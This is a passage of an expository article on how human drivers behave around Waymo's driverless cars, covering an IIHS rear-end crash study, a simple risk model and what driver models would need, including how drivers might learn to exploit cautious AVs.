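*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars in the same areas and years. One would expect the opposite if people follow AVs more closely. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

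The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file and judged which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared these with the crashes that human drivers did report. People don't report every crash they should, so this method probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The 40% doesn't contradict closer following, because the distance between the cars is only part of the risk:

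rate of being rear-ended = sudden slowdowns per mile × chance that the driver behind fails to stop

Suppose, hypothetically, that an AV slows down suddenly half as often as a human driver, and that closer following makes each slowdown 20% more likely to end in a crash. The rate of these crashes is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the human rate, or 40% lower. Teoh and colleagues didn't measure following distances or sudden braking, so their result can't confirm any of the three explanations for changed behaviour. It does show that if people take more risks behind Waymo's cars, something else about those cars more than offsets the added risk.

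The crash figures also explain why AVs got a reputation for being hit from behind. A rear-end crash between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers strike and are struck at about the same rate. Where human drivers would have 100 crashes of each kind, Waymo's cars would have 9 as the striking car and 60 as the struck one. Waymo's cars would therefore be the struck car in 87% of their rear-end crashes, even though human drivers hit them from behind less often than they hit each other.

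### What a driver model would need

Existing theory can explain some of these effects. In Siebinga and colleagues' merging model, the driver predicts where the other car will be and becomes less certain when that car has behaved inconsistently. Such a driver would perceive less risk near a smooth AV and might accept a smaller gap, even without knowing that it was an AV. Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that modellers should try this explanation before adding anything else.

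Drivers respond differently to the same car when only its appearance changes, and smoother motion can't explain this. The model needs a separate belief about AVs, which must vary between drivers if those who trust AVs and those who doubt them react in opposite ways. The values fitted by Reddy and colleagues offer a simple version, in which a simulated driver wants a shorter standstill gap behind a car that looks like an AV.

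A model of how drivers exploit AVs probably also needs to include learning. In the slip-road game from earlier, a driver yields if the chance that the other car goes is above 5.4%. Suppose a driver's initial belief about AVs is equivalent to having met ten, one of which went. After seeing nine more AVs wait, the driver puts the chance at 1 in 19, or 5.3%, and starts going first. If the driver instead grouped AVs with a thousand earlier cars, a hundred of which went, the same nine encounters would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.9%. To learn to exploit AVs, the driver has to count them separately from other cars.

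Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether AVs should vary their behaviour to discourage exploitation. In this game, an AV that went first in 6% of encounters would keep a well-informed driver yielding. But the AV would have to give way whenever the other driver also went, and drivers might learn that too.

None of these studies followed the same drivers for longer than an experiment, so the evidence for learning is the weakest. Researchers could record a group of commuters before AVs arrive in their city and for a year or two afterwards. They would also need to know when the company updated its software, because people might push in more after an update made the AV more cautious, even if they had learned nothing.
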